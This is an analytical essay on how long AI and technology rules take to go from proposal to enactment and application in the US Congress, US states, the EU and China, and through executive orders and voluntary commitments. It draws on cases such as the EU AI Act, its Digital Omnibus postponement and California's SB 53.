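Hung and colleagues chose these three examples to show that the gap between proposal and enactment can be long. The examples don't represent an average, and they include only bills that became law. None of them puts duties on AI developers, so they are weak precedents for a law that would.

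The 664 days is also close to the maximum. A bill must pass in the Congress in which it was introduced, so no federal law can take much more than 730 days from the introduction of its final bill to signature, however long its supporters have been trying. Someone who saw only these durations, without knowing that bills expire at the end of each Congress, might reasonably conclude that Congress either acts within two years or not at all.

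### What the two-year reset hides

When a Congress ends, a sponsor who wants to continue must introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and starts again in committee. Votes in the old Congress have no formal effect in the new one. The table below shows how long five efforts at technology legislation have run, counted from the first version and from the last. The first version is an early bill with the same core provisions, and choosing it involves some judgement.

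| Measure | First version | Latest bill | Outcome | Days from first version | Days from latest bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecommunications Act of 1996 | 22 Nov 1993 | 30 Mar 1995 | Signed 8 Feb 1996 | 808 | 315 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | 10 Jun 2020 | 1 Jul 2021 | Signed 9 Aug 2022 | 790 | 404 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 18 Jun 2024 | 16 Jan 2025 | Signed 19 May 2025 | 335 | 123 |
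| Comprehensive privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 | 21 Jun 2022 | 25 Jun 2024 | Died 3 Jan 2025 | 927, without success | 192, without success |
| Kids Online Safety Act | 16 Feb 2022 | 14 May 2025 | Pending on 17 Nov 2026 | 1,735 so far | 552 so far |

The three enacted laws took an average of 281 days from the introduction of the final bill to signature, and 644 days from the first version. The usual measure, which starts with the final bill, therefore leaves out more than half of the time for these laws.

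The Telecommunications Act, which rewrote the rules for phone and cable companies, is the clearest example. The House overwhelmingly passed an earlier version in June 1994, but the Senate never voted on its own bill, and Congress started over in 1995.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, has a more complicated history. Congress put the subsidy programme into the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021, 205 days after the first version of the proposal was introduced. Congress did not fund the programme until 19 months later, in a bill that had begun as the budget for Congress's own offices. A forecasting question about when the proposal would pass would have needed to specify whether the programme or the funding counted.

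The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. The Senate passed the first version in December 2024, a month before that Congress ended, and the bill died in the House. It had to start over in the next Congress, but senators still agreed on it, and the second version passed the Senate 28 days after its introduction.

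The same didn't happen with the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care, making them take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't, and the sponsors introduced it for a third time in 2025. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for its own package (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). That package leaves out the duty of care, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By mid-November senators were hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

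That case shows the limits of the stage table. The Senate passed the bill 91–3, which is about as strong a signal as a bill can get, but more than two years later there was still no law because the chambers disagreed about one provision. That disagreement lasted into the next Congress, as the consensus on TAKE IT DOWN did.

Privacy has the least clear start date of the five. In July 2022 a House committee approved the first of the two bills by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its 2024 successor did not get through committee. The count could also start much earlier, in April 2011, when Senators John Kerry and John McCain introduced a broad privacy bill. That would make almost 14 years without a law by the time the 2024 bill died.

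Applying the method for pending proposals to the five cases gives three successes in 4,595 days of waiting, counted from the first version of each proposal, or one success every 4.2 years. The three successes alone took 1.8 years on average. If the privacy case is counted from 2011, the first figure rises to one success every 7.9 years. None of these is a usable base rate, because the five cases are well-known efforts and not a random sample.

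A forecaster first has to decide whether the question is about a particular bill or the idea behind it. A bill expires when its Congress ends, so the end of the Congress is a competing risk, but the idea can be reintroduced in the next one. If an idea has a 10% chance of becoming law in each Congress, its chance over three Congresses is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This assumes that the chances are equal and independent, which they probably aren't. Volden and Wiseman note that many House-passed bills that died on the Senate floor became law in a later Congress, which suggests that getting far in one Congress raises the odds in the next.

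Congress will have to start again in January 2027 on anything it hasn't enacted by then, including the three proposals for regulating frontier AI that members had put forward by early December 2026.

### State legislatures

States pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does. Quorum puts the state average at about 26% over the past decade, nearly five times its figure for Congress. States also tend to have tighter calendars. In California, bills that passed between 2007 and 2022 took 32 to 33 weeks on average from introduction to the final vote in the legislature, according to Plural, another bill-tracking company. That average barely changed between sessions, despite changes of governor and turnover in the legislature, presumably because members introduce most bills in January and February and vote on them in late August and early September. Individual bills took anywhere from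 one week to nearly 100.

Four state AI bills give a sense of how this works for the kind of law that AI forecasters ask about.

| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Days to decision | Application date | Days to application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sep 2024 | 235 | None | None |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | Signed 29 Sep 2025 | 265 | 1 Jan 2026 | 359 |
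| New York RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | Signed Dec 2025 | About 290 | 1 Jan 2027 | 667 |
| Colorado AI Act | 10 Apr 2024 | Signed 17 May 2024 | 37 | 1 Feb 2026 as enacted; 30 Jun 2026 after an August 2025 postponement | 662, then 811 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Large AI companies lobbied against the bill and it drew national attention, but it still reached its final vote in 29 weeks, slightly faster than the average California bill that passes. The controversy may well have contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

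Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, came back the following year with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The process took 600 days from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. This can be counted as one idea that took 600 days or, if the bills are too different, as two that took 235 and 265 days. SB 53 is considerably weaker, so someone who wanted the original requirements would say that California never adopted them.

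Even the 265 days is a little misleading, because a forecaster reading the January text would not have seen the law's main transparency duties. Wiener added them to SB 53 in July 2025, after the experts had reported, and Newsom signed the bill less than three months later.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, about 100 days after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Most of the time between introduction and signing came after the legislature had voted. That almost never happens with a federal bill, so the federal rule of thumb that the last stage is short doesn't carry over. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

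Colorado moved fastest. To prevent discrimination, its AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers introduced it four weeks before the end of the annual session and passed it on the last day. Governor Jared Polis signed it but voiced reservations and urged the legislature to improve it before companies had to comply in February 2026.

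The Colorado legislature tried and failed to amend the act in its 2025 session. In August 2025, five months before the act was due to apply, a special session postponed the application date to 30 June 2026 without settling what the law should require. Compliance would therefore start at least 811 days after the bill's introduction, although the legislature and the governor had taken only 37 days to adopt it. The quick vote had mostly postponed the negotiation until after adoption. Someone who forecast in April 2024 that Colorado would adopt an AI law that spring would have been right, but if they had then relied on the application date in the text, they would have been wrong by at least five months.

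## Laws of the European Union

Like Colorado, the EU postponed its AI law before companies had to obey it. The postponement took about eight months to pass, in the summer of 2026. The average EU law takes 20 months, and the AI Act itself took more than three years.

### The ordinary legislative procedure

Nearly all EU technology laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives the Parliament and the Council equal power over the text. It allows up to three readings, but most laws need only one:

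1. The Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament and the Council. Apart from a few special cases, nobody else can propose an EU law.
2. A committee of the Parliament amends the proposal, guided by one member called the rapporteur, and votes on a mandate for negotiations. Other members can challenge that mandate before the full Parliament, which sometimes votes on the mandate itself.
3. National officials and then ministers work out the Council's position. It usually needs a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population.
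4. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in private sessions called trilogues until they reach a provisional agreement.
5. The member states' ambassadors check that the agreement has a majority, and the Council promises in a letter to accept it. The Parliament then votes for the agreed text as its first-reading position, and the Council completes adoption by approving that position.

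Sometimes the Parliament settles its first-reading position before it reaches an agreement with the Council, often because an election is near. The talks then lead to an "early second reading", in which the Council adopts the negotiated text as its own first-reading position and the Parliament accepts it unchanged. The GDPR passed this way. In a full second reading, the Parliament amends the Council's position by a majority of all its members. If the Council rejects the amendments, a conciliation committee has to agree on a joint text for a third reading.

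The later stages used to be common. The shares below come from the European Parliament's official account of the 2019–2024 term, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

| Parliamentary term | Laws signed | First reading | Early second reading | Full second reading | Third reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2004 | 405 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2004–2009 | 447 | 72% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
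| 2009–2014 | 495 | 85% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2014–2019 | 401 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 2019–2024 | 415 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

EU laws still occasionally go to a third reading. In July 2026 the Parliament approved a conciliation agreement on an air passengers' rights proposal that had been stuck in the Council for more than a decade (Ferguson, Sochacka and Scipioni, 2026, *Plenary round-up*).

A provisional agreement is strong evidence that a law will follow, but member states occasionally reject one. In December 2023 they failed to confirm a deal on the rights of people who work through digital platforms, and the negotiators returned with a new version two months later. The worst case is a 2016 proposal on social security for people who work in another member state. National ambassadors rejected agreements on it in 2019 and 2021. The Parliament approved a new one in July 2026, but the Council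 still had to adopt it formally.

### Average durations

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, laws agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months in the 2019–2024 term and 18 months in the term before. Those agreed at second reading took an average of 39 months in both terms. These averages cover only laws that passed, and measure the time from the Commission's proposal to the day the presidents of the Parliament and the Council sign the law.

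The average time to pass a law at first reading fell from 18 months to 17 in the 2019–2024 term because the Parliament made more use of its urgent procedure, which skips most of the committee work. It used the procedure for 61 laws, mostly to deal with Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, compared with three in the previous term. The 61 laws took 1.7 months on average. Without them, the first-reading average for 2019–2024 is 20 months, so ordinary laws seem to have taken about two months longer than in the previous term.

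The 39-month figure for laws finished at second reading in 2019–2024 mostly reflects one delayed budget. Almost all of the 60 laws were spending programmes under the EU's seven-year budget. The outgoing Parliament had voted on them before the 2019 election, and the talks then had to wait for a new Parliament, a new Commission and a budget deal during the pandemic. The GDPR, also finished at second reading, took 51 months from proposal to signature.

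Both averages rose during the term. After four and a half years, they were 15 and 37 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). This is again the problem of censored cases, and here it made a difference of two months.

### Why most proposals succeed

The Commission made 468 proposals during the 2019–2024 term. In the same five years, 415 proposals became law, including some left over from the previous term, and the Commission withdrew 43. So 91% of the proposals that were either adopted or withdrawn became law. In the 118th US Congress, 1.4% of measures became law.

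Most of the gap comes from who can propose laws. The Commission made about 94 proposals a year, while members of Congress introduced about 9,700 measures a year in 2023 and 2024. An American legislator can introduce a bill simply to make a point. The Commission usually spends months or years consulting and drafting first, and it has little reason to propose something that most governments oppose. A Commission proposal is therefore more like a bill that has cleared a committee or passed the Senate. Even those bills became law only 31% to 64% of the time in the Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied.

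EU proposals also don't lapse at elections, which helps them pass. The Parliament elected in 2019 inherited 130 unfinished files. Its leaders resumed 117 of them where the old Parliament had stopped, restarted three and asked the Commission to withdraw ten. Over its full term, the Parliament rejected only two proposals outright.

The 91% completion share is slightly too high, because some files are never resolved. A 2015 proposal on national bans for genetically modified food was still blocked in 2024, although the Parliament had asked the Commission to withdraw it. But blocked files can still pass, as a law to put more women on company boards did after ten years in the Council. If all of the roughly 120 files pending at the end of the term eventually failed, the completion share would be 72%, which is a reasonable lower bound.

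Excluding the urgent files, 354 proposals became law, after 24 months on average, and 43 were withdrawn, so 89% of these proposals became law. With withdrawal as a competing risk, the constant-hazard formula gives an ordinary new proposal roughly a 35% chance of being signed within one year, 56% within two and 69% within three. The one-year figure is surely too high for a large and disputed law, since the Parliament and the Council can each need more than a year to settle a position.

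### Studies of what makes EU laws fast or slow

*Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza, 2022) uses survival analysis to explain why some EU laws take longer than others. It covers 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed and the EU enacted between 1999 and 2009 under co-decision, the older name for the ordinary legislative procedure. Laws passed faster when they were urgent, when a European Parliament election was approaching, and when the Parliament and the Council traded concessions within a single proposal. They took longer when they were negotiated as part of a package of several proposals, and when the lead negotiators, the Parliament's rapporteur and the government holding the Council's rotating presidency, were far apart ideologically.

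The sample includes only laws passed by 2009, so it leaves out slower proposals from years such as 2008 and makes late proposals look faster than they really were. A bigger worry is that the decade may not represent current lawmaking, because more than a fifth of laws in its first half went to a third reading, a stage that has since almost vanished.

Kirpsza also reviews earlier studies. Golub found that majority voting in the Council speeds decisions up and that involving the Parliament slows them down. Klüver and Sagarzazu (2013) agreed about the Parliament, and found that laws take longer when the EU institutions want different things and that decisions come faster towards the end of a government's six-month Council presidency. Hurka and Haag (2020) found that complex laws and entirely new ones take significantly longer.

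Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013) found that consulting outside groups prolongs negotiations, even though consultation is supposed to settle arguments early. The Commission may consult more widely when it expects strong disagreement. In that case, extensive consultation would still help forecasters predict delay, even if it caused none of it.

Golub found that laws take longer when the institutions have more to do, as did Klüver and Sagarzazu. Hurka and Haag found the opposite for the period after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. One possible explanation is that busy periods now contain more easy files. The pandemic came too late for their study, but it shows how this could happen. In 2020 the Commission made 90 proposals, compared with 49 in the same year of the previous term, and the Parliament handled 29 files under its urgent procedure. In data like these, a heavy workload would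 seem to speed up laws, even though it had not made any individual law pass sooner.

Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* reports that, despite major disputes about method, studies of EU lawmaking consistently find that majority voting shortens the process, while a stronger Parliament and disagreement among governments lengthen it. Häge doubts the theory behind the finding on disagreement, though. In Häge's computer simulation of bargaining in the Council, adding negotiators or making them more patient lengthened the talks, but the spread of their opinions had little effect.

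### Technology laws against the average

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act on the same day. The first limits the power of the largest platforms over their markets, and the second governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Both passed at first reading in about 20 months, the average for ordinary first-reading files. The AI Act also passed at first reading, but it took nearly twice as long.

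| Proposal | Proposed | Outcome | Months to outcome | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Markets Act | 15 Dec 2020 | Signed 14 Sep 2022 | 21 | 2 May 2023 |
| Digital Services Act | 15 Dec 2020 | Signed 19 Oct 2022 | 22 | 17 Feb 2024 |
| AI Act | 21 Apr 2021 | Signed 13 Jun 2024 | 38 | 2 Feb 2025 to 2 Aug 2028, by duty |
| AI Liability Directive | 28 Sep 2022 | Commission announced withdrawal 11 Feb 2025 | 29 | Never |
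| ePrivacy Regulation | 10 Jan 2017 | Commission announced withdrawal 11 Feb 2025 | 97 | Never |

Most of the time taken to agree the AI Act went on settling the Council's and the Parliament's opening positions. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, 594 days after the proposal, and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, after 784 days. Formal negotiations then took less than six months and ended with a deal on 9 December 2023. The law was complex and new, so its slowness fits Hurka and Haag's findings. The Parliament had also divided the file among two lead committees and more than four advisory ones, and both institutions had to work out the rules added for general-purpose models.

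The two withdrawn proposals stalled at different stages. The ePrivacy Regulation would have set rules for confidential communications and online tracking. The Parliament was ready to negotiate within a year, but the Council needed four years to agree a position, and the talks that followed produced no deal. The AI Liability Directive, meant to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, never reached negotiations. The Commission said it withdrew both partly because it foresaw no agreement.

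Three of the five proposals in the table became law, but that share would be far too pessimistic an estimate for EU technology proposals, since the two failures were included because they failed. They do show that a proposal's still being pending can be weak evidence that it will pass. The ePrivacy Regulation was formally pending for eight years, and for most of that time it was probably less likely to become law than a new proposal.

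### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to apply from August 2027.

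By late 2025 the EU wasn't ready for the August 2026 date. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The Commission submitted its fix, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *'I/A' Item Note* (2026). It proposed to start the high-risk duties six or twelve months after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Council and the Parliament both rejected the floating date because they wanted certainty. They fixed the start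 dates at December 2027 and August 2028 instead.

The Council was ready to negotiate on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Parliament's vote was 569 to 45. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products held them up, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and they reached a deal on 7 May. Six days later the Council sent its letter promising to accept the text, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, the presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. (The European Parliament's own implementation timeline gives 29 May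 as the adoption date, a month too early.)

The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

| Stage | AI Act (days) | Digital Omnibus on AI (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal until both institutions are ready to negotiate | 784 | 127 |
| Negotiations until provisional agreement | 178 | 42 |
| Provisional agreement until entry into force | 236 | 81 |
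| Total | 1,198 | 250 |

Every stage went faster, including the last one, which is mostly translation, legal checks and scheduled votes. The Omnibus was narrower than the AI Act and amended existing rules instead of creating a new system, but the August deadline probably mattered more. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the legislators gave the high-risk dates "utmost priority" because of the deadline. If they had missed it, companies would have had to follow rules that the legislators had already agreed to delay.

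The AI Act's calendar now looks like this, with each duration counted from the Commission's proposal of April 2021:

| Duty | Original date | Current date | Years from proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bans on prohibited practices | 2 Feb 2025 | Unchanged | 3.8 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 Aug 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 |
| Most other rules | 2 Aug 2026 | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 6.6 |
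| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 7.3 |

Some duties in the Omnibus took effect much sooner. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission hadn't proposed this ban. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than nine months later. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until the same date to start marking their output as artificial. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give them until February 2027, and the Parliament until November 2026.

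The Omnibus is an example of fast lawmaking for forecasts of when the EU will next legislate on AI, but it delayed the date when high-risk systems must meet the EU's requirements. On the day before the Commission proposed it, the law in force set a start date less than nine months away. A forecast that relied on that date was wrong by 16 months for stand-alone systems. The EU had postponed its medical device rules in 2020 and had twice postponed its rules on products linked to deforestation, so a delay deserved some weight even before the proposal appeared.

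Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo's main objection is that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but the point about time seems right. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published as of October 2026, and the others were still in development. A second postponement is therefore quite possible. If it moved as fast as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the new December deadline.

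## Executive orders, agency rules and voluntary commitments

The EU's eight-month postponement still needed votes in the Parliament and the Council. Governments can also make rules without a legislative vote, but the time this takes varies widely. A US President can sign an executive order in a day, while the federal workplace safety agency once took 19 years to issue one standard.

Much of this spread depends on whom the text binds. An executive order instructs officials who work for the President, and a voluntary commitment covers only the companies that agreed to it, so few outsiders can delay either one. An agency rule binds people who never agreed to it, and American law gives them the right to comment beforehand and sue afterwards. Agencies can spend years preparing for both. Chinese regulators also invite comments, but companies can't ask a court to strike down the resulting rule.

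### Executive orders

An executive order takes effect when the President signs it, unless the text sets a later date. The White House rarely publishes a draft, so there is usually little warning and no proposal date to count from. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in technology. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a similar one, according to Fortune (2026). It lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access four weeks before the signing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

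Presidents also use orders when Congress won't act. In December 2025, after some Republican legislators had tried and failed to block state AI laws by attaching a moratorium to must-pass bills, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department and other agencies to act against those laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order did not cancel any of those laws itself, so the agencies still had to go to court or write their own rules, and the signature date doesn't show how long that takes.

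Many orders give agencies short deadlines. The June 2026 order set many deadlines of 30 to 60 days, according to Hogan Lovells' *Executive Order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"*. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether agencies meet them. On 9 September, 99 days after the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the vetting framework, which was still confidential. Someone who had forecast that the framework would be ready by August would have had no public text to check the forecast against.

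Even a simple instruction takes time to spread. On 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Some agencies were still saying "AI" 68 days later (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026), but the President's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

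In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) could verify from public evidence the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two earlier AI orders and a related statute. The Biden administration, by contrast, reported that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year of its 2023 AI order. That was the government's own count, but it suggests that agencies can meet short deadlines while the White House is watching closely.

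### Company commitments and the Accord

On 4 May 2023 the White House met the heads of four AI companies. On 21 July, 78 days later, it announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House said the companies would undertake these commitments immediately. But the July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The first-round companies' commitments therefore began to apply only when someone built a stronger model.

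The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Under the accord, companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

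The September text set no deadlines. The companies agreed on them on 3 December, in a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The task force had started work in October with a 120-day deadline of its own, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Reuters reported the main deadlines for the companies in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, 93 days after the signing, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, 124 days after the signing.

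Hiring an auditor is much easier than finishing an audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the end of January. A forecaster could reasonably give a high probability to six signed audit contracts by New Year and a much lower one to six completed audits by mid-2027.

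### China's administrative measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its draft Interim Measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May and issued the final text with six other agencies on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The regulators made substantive changes in that time. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. In the final version, the regulators instead ask providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and they exempt organisations that don't offer their systems to the public.

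| Chinese measure | Draft published | Entry into force | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 186 |
| "Deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) | 28 Jan 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 347 |
| Generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 126 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 Sep 2024 | 1 Sep 2025 | 352 |

These four finished measures took 253 days on average, about as long as the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI. The generative AI measures are the best known of the four and the fastest, so a forecaster who remembered only those would expect the next Chinese AI rule in half the average time.

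Some Chinese regulations take far longer. The same regulator published draft regulations on network data security on 14 November 2021, and they entered into force 1,144 days later, on 1 January 2025. The regulations needed approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, which may explain part of the difference.

### How a US agency writes a binding rule

Most binding federal rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking:

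1. The agency finds authority for the rule in a statute, collects evidence and estimates costs and benefits.
2. For significant rules, a White House office reviews the draft. The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
3. Anyone may comment, often for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency considers the comments, revises the text, sends it through White House review again if it is significant, and publishes the final rule with its reasons.
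5. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for major rules. Opponents can sue.

The comment period is a small part of the total time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the 58 significant workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 (*Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting*, 2012). They took more than seven years on average from the start of work to the final standard, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The experts and officials GAO consulted blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding test that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

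This average covers only standards that OSHA finished, and OSHA is slow even for an American agency. In 2009 GAO looked at 16 rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. A four-year rule that starts on inauguration day finishes as the presidential term ends. If OSHA's rules had a constant hazard of completion and a seven-year mean, only 44% of those eventually completed would be finished within a single term.

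Scholars disagree about whether rulemaking has slowed. Legal writers have long argued that extra analysis and court challenges have "ossified" it. *Is Federal Rule-making "Ossified"?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested this on a large set of rules and found that agencies still issued many rules, and did so fairly quickly. The extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, though this effect weakened or reversed as a proposal aged. The advocacy group Public Citizen reached the opposite conclusion in *Unsafe Delays* (2016), which looked at more recent and more important rules.

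Some of this disagreement is about when to start counting. Yackee and Yackee start when an agency publishes a proposed rule, but for hard rules much of the delay can come earlier. OSHA put a rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease, on its public agenda in 1997, published the proposal in September 2013 and published the final rule in March 2016. The rule took two and a half years from the proposal, but more than 18 from its listing on the agenda. Typical rules are also a poor guide to contested ones, and a rule that put heavy duties on AI developers would surely be contested.

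More recent cases don't look faster. OSHA formally asked for information about a rule on workplace heat in October 2021 and published a proposal in August 2024. It was still holding hearings in the summer of 2025, nearly four years after that request.

### When the law sets a deadline for its own guidance

Legislators often leave the details to an agency and give it a deadline. The AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk. That would have given companies six months to work out whether the high-risk duties covered them before those duties were due to apply. The Commission missed the date. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, this was the second deadline it had missed, and officials said they needed more time to take in feedback from companies and others.

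The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models was also late. It was due by 2 May 2025 and came out 69 days later, on 10 July, only 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

American experience suggests that regulators often miss deadlines for new rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, set hundreds of such deadlines. Three years later, regulators had missed about three in five of the deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks has also led to delays. Congress gave the cybersecurity agency CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal about three weeks late, in April 2024, and then missed the final deadline in October 2025, more than three and a half years after the President signed the law.

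Agencies rarely finish guidance before a statutory deadline and usually face no penalty for finishing late, so the deadline is best read as roughly the earliest date the guidance will appear.

### Speed against durability

A president can issue an executive order alone, and a successor can revoke it just as easily. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Much of the order (Federal Register, 2023) told agencies what to do "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". One part went further and required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make that reporting a regular requirement, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

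*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues) compares this reversal to treaties that governments sign and later abandon. It argues that a commitment lasts only if someone at home is willing to give something up to keep it, and advises watching changes of government more closely than summits. This advice is easy to apply to executive orders because inauguration dates are fixed. Trump's June 2026 order was signed 963 days before the next inauguration, on 20 January 2029, when a newly elected President could revoke it.

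A final agency rule is harder to undo, because to repeal it the agency normally has to go through notice and comment again, the same slow procedure that delayed the rule.

The 2023 company commitments were legally weaker than Biden's order, but nobody withdrew them when Trump revoked it. To assess whether the companies had kept them, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the text, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. They gave each of the 16 companies one point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13%.

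Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the 53% "average compliance", but it measures public evidence of compliance. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that did the work without publicising it scored zero for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The 53% therefore probably understates compliance. It may also overstate the effect of the commitments, because it counts things companies would have done anyway.

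The 2023 average is the wrong reference class for the Accord. Five of the six Accord companies signed the 2023 commitments, and four of those five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) scored at least 60%. The Accord also has dates and outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so outsiders may still find it hard to check whether the companies have complied.

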